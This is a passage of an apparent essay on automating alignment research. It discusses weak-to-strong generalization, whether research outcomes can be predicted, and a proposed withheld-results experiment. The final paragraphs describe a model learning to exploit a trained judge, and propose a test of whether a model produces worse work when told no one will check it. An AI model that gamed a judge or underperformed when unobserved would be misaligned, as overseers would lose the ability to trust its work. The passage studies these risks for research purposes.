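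The study is a partial test of weak-to-strong generalization. The grader was no more capable than the student, but it had the benefit of hindsight because its lists of requirements came from finished papers. In a run with a 4B student and a 30B grader, the share of requirements met rose from 12.0% to 29.7% with the full method and to 20.9% when the grader had only general guidelines, so the lists accounted for about half of the gain. Nobody carried out the plans, so the final evaluation relied on expert opinion, and the reliability of that kind of judgment is in question.

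The question of which of two research ideas will work better has a correct answer. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) picked the better idea more often than experts in natural language processing did, and it was right 63.6% of the time in a further test. To check whether the system relied on surface features such as complexity, the researchers compared its accuracy on pairs where the more complex idea had won with its accuracy on pairs where the simpler one had. They repeated this for many other surface features, and the differences were small.

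*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) finetuned 8B models for the same kind of task. Its dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Neither study is a weak-to-strong test, because the models in both learned from actual results, but such models could serve as the strong ceiling in one. The accuracy of the earlier system suggests that research outcomes are predictable enough for a good judge to beat chance, though perhaps not by much.

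### Research with and without a number to raise

How far these results extend depends on how closely alignment research resembles the tasks studied. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research is judged mainly by whether a precise measurement improved, and the studies by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues fit this category. Carlsmith thinks a lot of empirical alignment research resembles normal science, where researchers must interpret experiments but have well-tested habits for doing so. Conceptual research, which depends on whether an argument holds, is the hardest to evaluate.

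Some capabilities research has the same difficulty, so companies have a commercial reason to solve some of it. But a reader pointed out in a reply to the essay on LessWrong that capabilities research is eventually tested against objective measures such as revenue, whereas alignment research can only be tested against human judgment.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research, and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He classes choosing what to measure as conceptual work, even though empirical researchers usually do it, because there is no verifiable signal of progress. He expects agents to automate the experiments well before they automate the choice of what to measure. He warns that developers may be better at building training processes that produce aligned systems than at measuring alignment,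 in which case optimizing the best available metric could lead to a worse system than following their best guess about training.

Wen and colleagues expect a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision to get past this limit. That seems right if the solution is general, but it's hard to see how anyone would show that it is. They needed labels to find out that their own method had brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

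Bowkis and colleagues state the difficulty in general terms. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope the skill transfers. To check whether it had, they would need to grade the new experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. Otherwise, they would need a theory of generalization good enough to predict the transfer, or a better way to judge the work. PGR on chat preferences or mathematics is limited evidence about research for the same reason, since checking that the result transfers would require grading the research.

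They are especially worried about combining many findings into one estimate of whether a system is safe. Suppose ten papers each conclude that it is, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is around 5%. So the overall conclusion could be far too confident even if every paper is careful. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Debate and similar forms of scalable oversight don't yet have a good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

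### An experiment with withheld results

Completed research offers a way to test some of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using studies whose results came out after a model's training data ends, so that the model has to judge the work without having read the answer. Older models would have more such studies to work with. A weak-to-strong version could go as follows:

1. Collect pairs of proposals that address the same question and whose results are known to the organizers. Remove the results and anything that hints at them.
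2. Have weak judges choose the more promising proposal in each training pair. Use a small model in one version and people from outside the field in another.
3. Finetune a strong model on those choices, with the settings and stopping point fixed in advance.
4. For comparison, train copies of the strong model on the true results and on random choices, and prompt another copy without training it.
5. Test all of them once, on pairs from research areas that didn't appear in training.

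Suppose the weak judges are right 55% of the time, the untrained strong model 58%, the student 61%, and the model trained on true results 65%. PGR would be 0.6, but half of the student's 6-point lead over its judges was there before training, so the result that matters is the 3 points that training added. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of that gain could be about 2 points, so the test would need something like 5,000 pairs. Judging by the dataset of leaderboard results, a test of that size seems feasible.

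Pairs drawn from leaderboards would test only research that aims to improve a measurable score. A second set of pairs should therefore require judgment, such as deciding which of two published conclusions later work supported. Experts would have to decide what counts as support, and questions that researchers have settled may be easier than those still open. But if methods that recover much of the performance gap on leaderboard pairs also do so on these, developers would have some reason to trust results from gradable tasks. If results on the two sets are unrelated, a high PGR on a benchmark would be little help in choosing a method for open-ended work.

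Researchers should then test the trained judge by training another model to write proposals that the judge scores highly. They would run a random sample of the experiments this model proposed early and late in training. If the judge's scores rise while the results don't improve, the model has learned to exploit the judge. Running the experiments would take the most resources, but experiments on small models can take a few hours each.

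The same setup allows a limited test of how a model behaves without oversight. The organizers could tell the proposal writer in half the cases that someone will run its experiment, and in the rest that nobody will, then run a sample from both groups. Worse proposals in the second group would be a clear warning, but equal quality would be weaker evidence that the model behaves well without oversight, because a capable model might suspect that the organizers were going to check every proposal.
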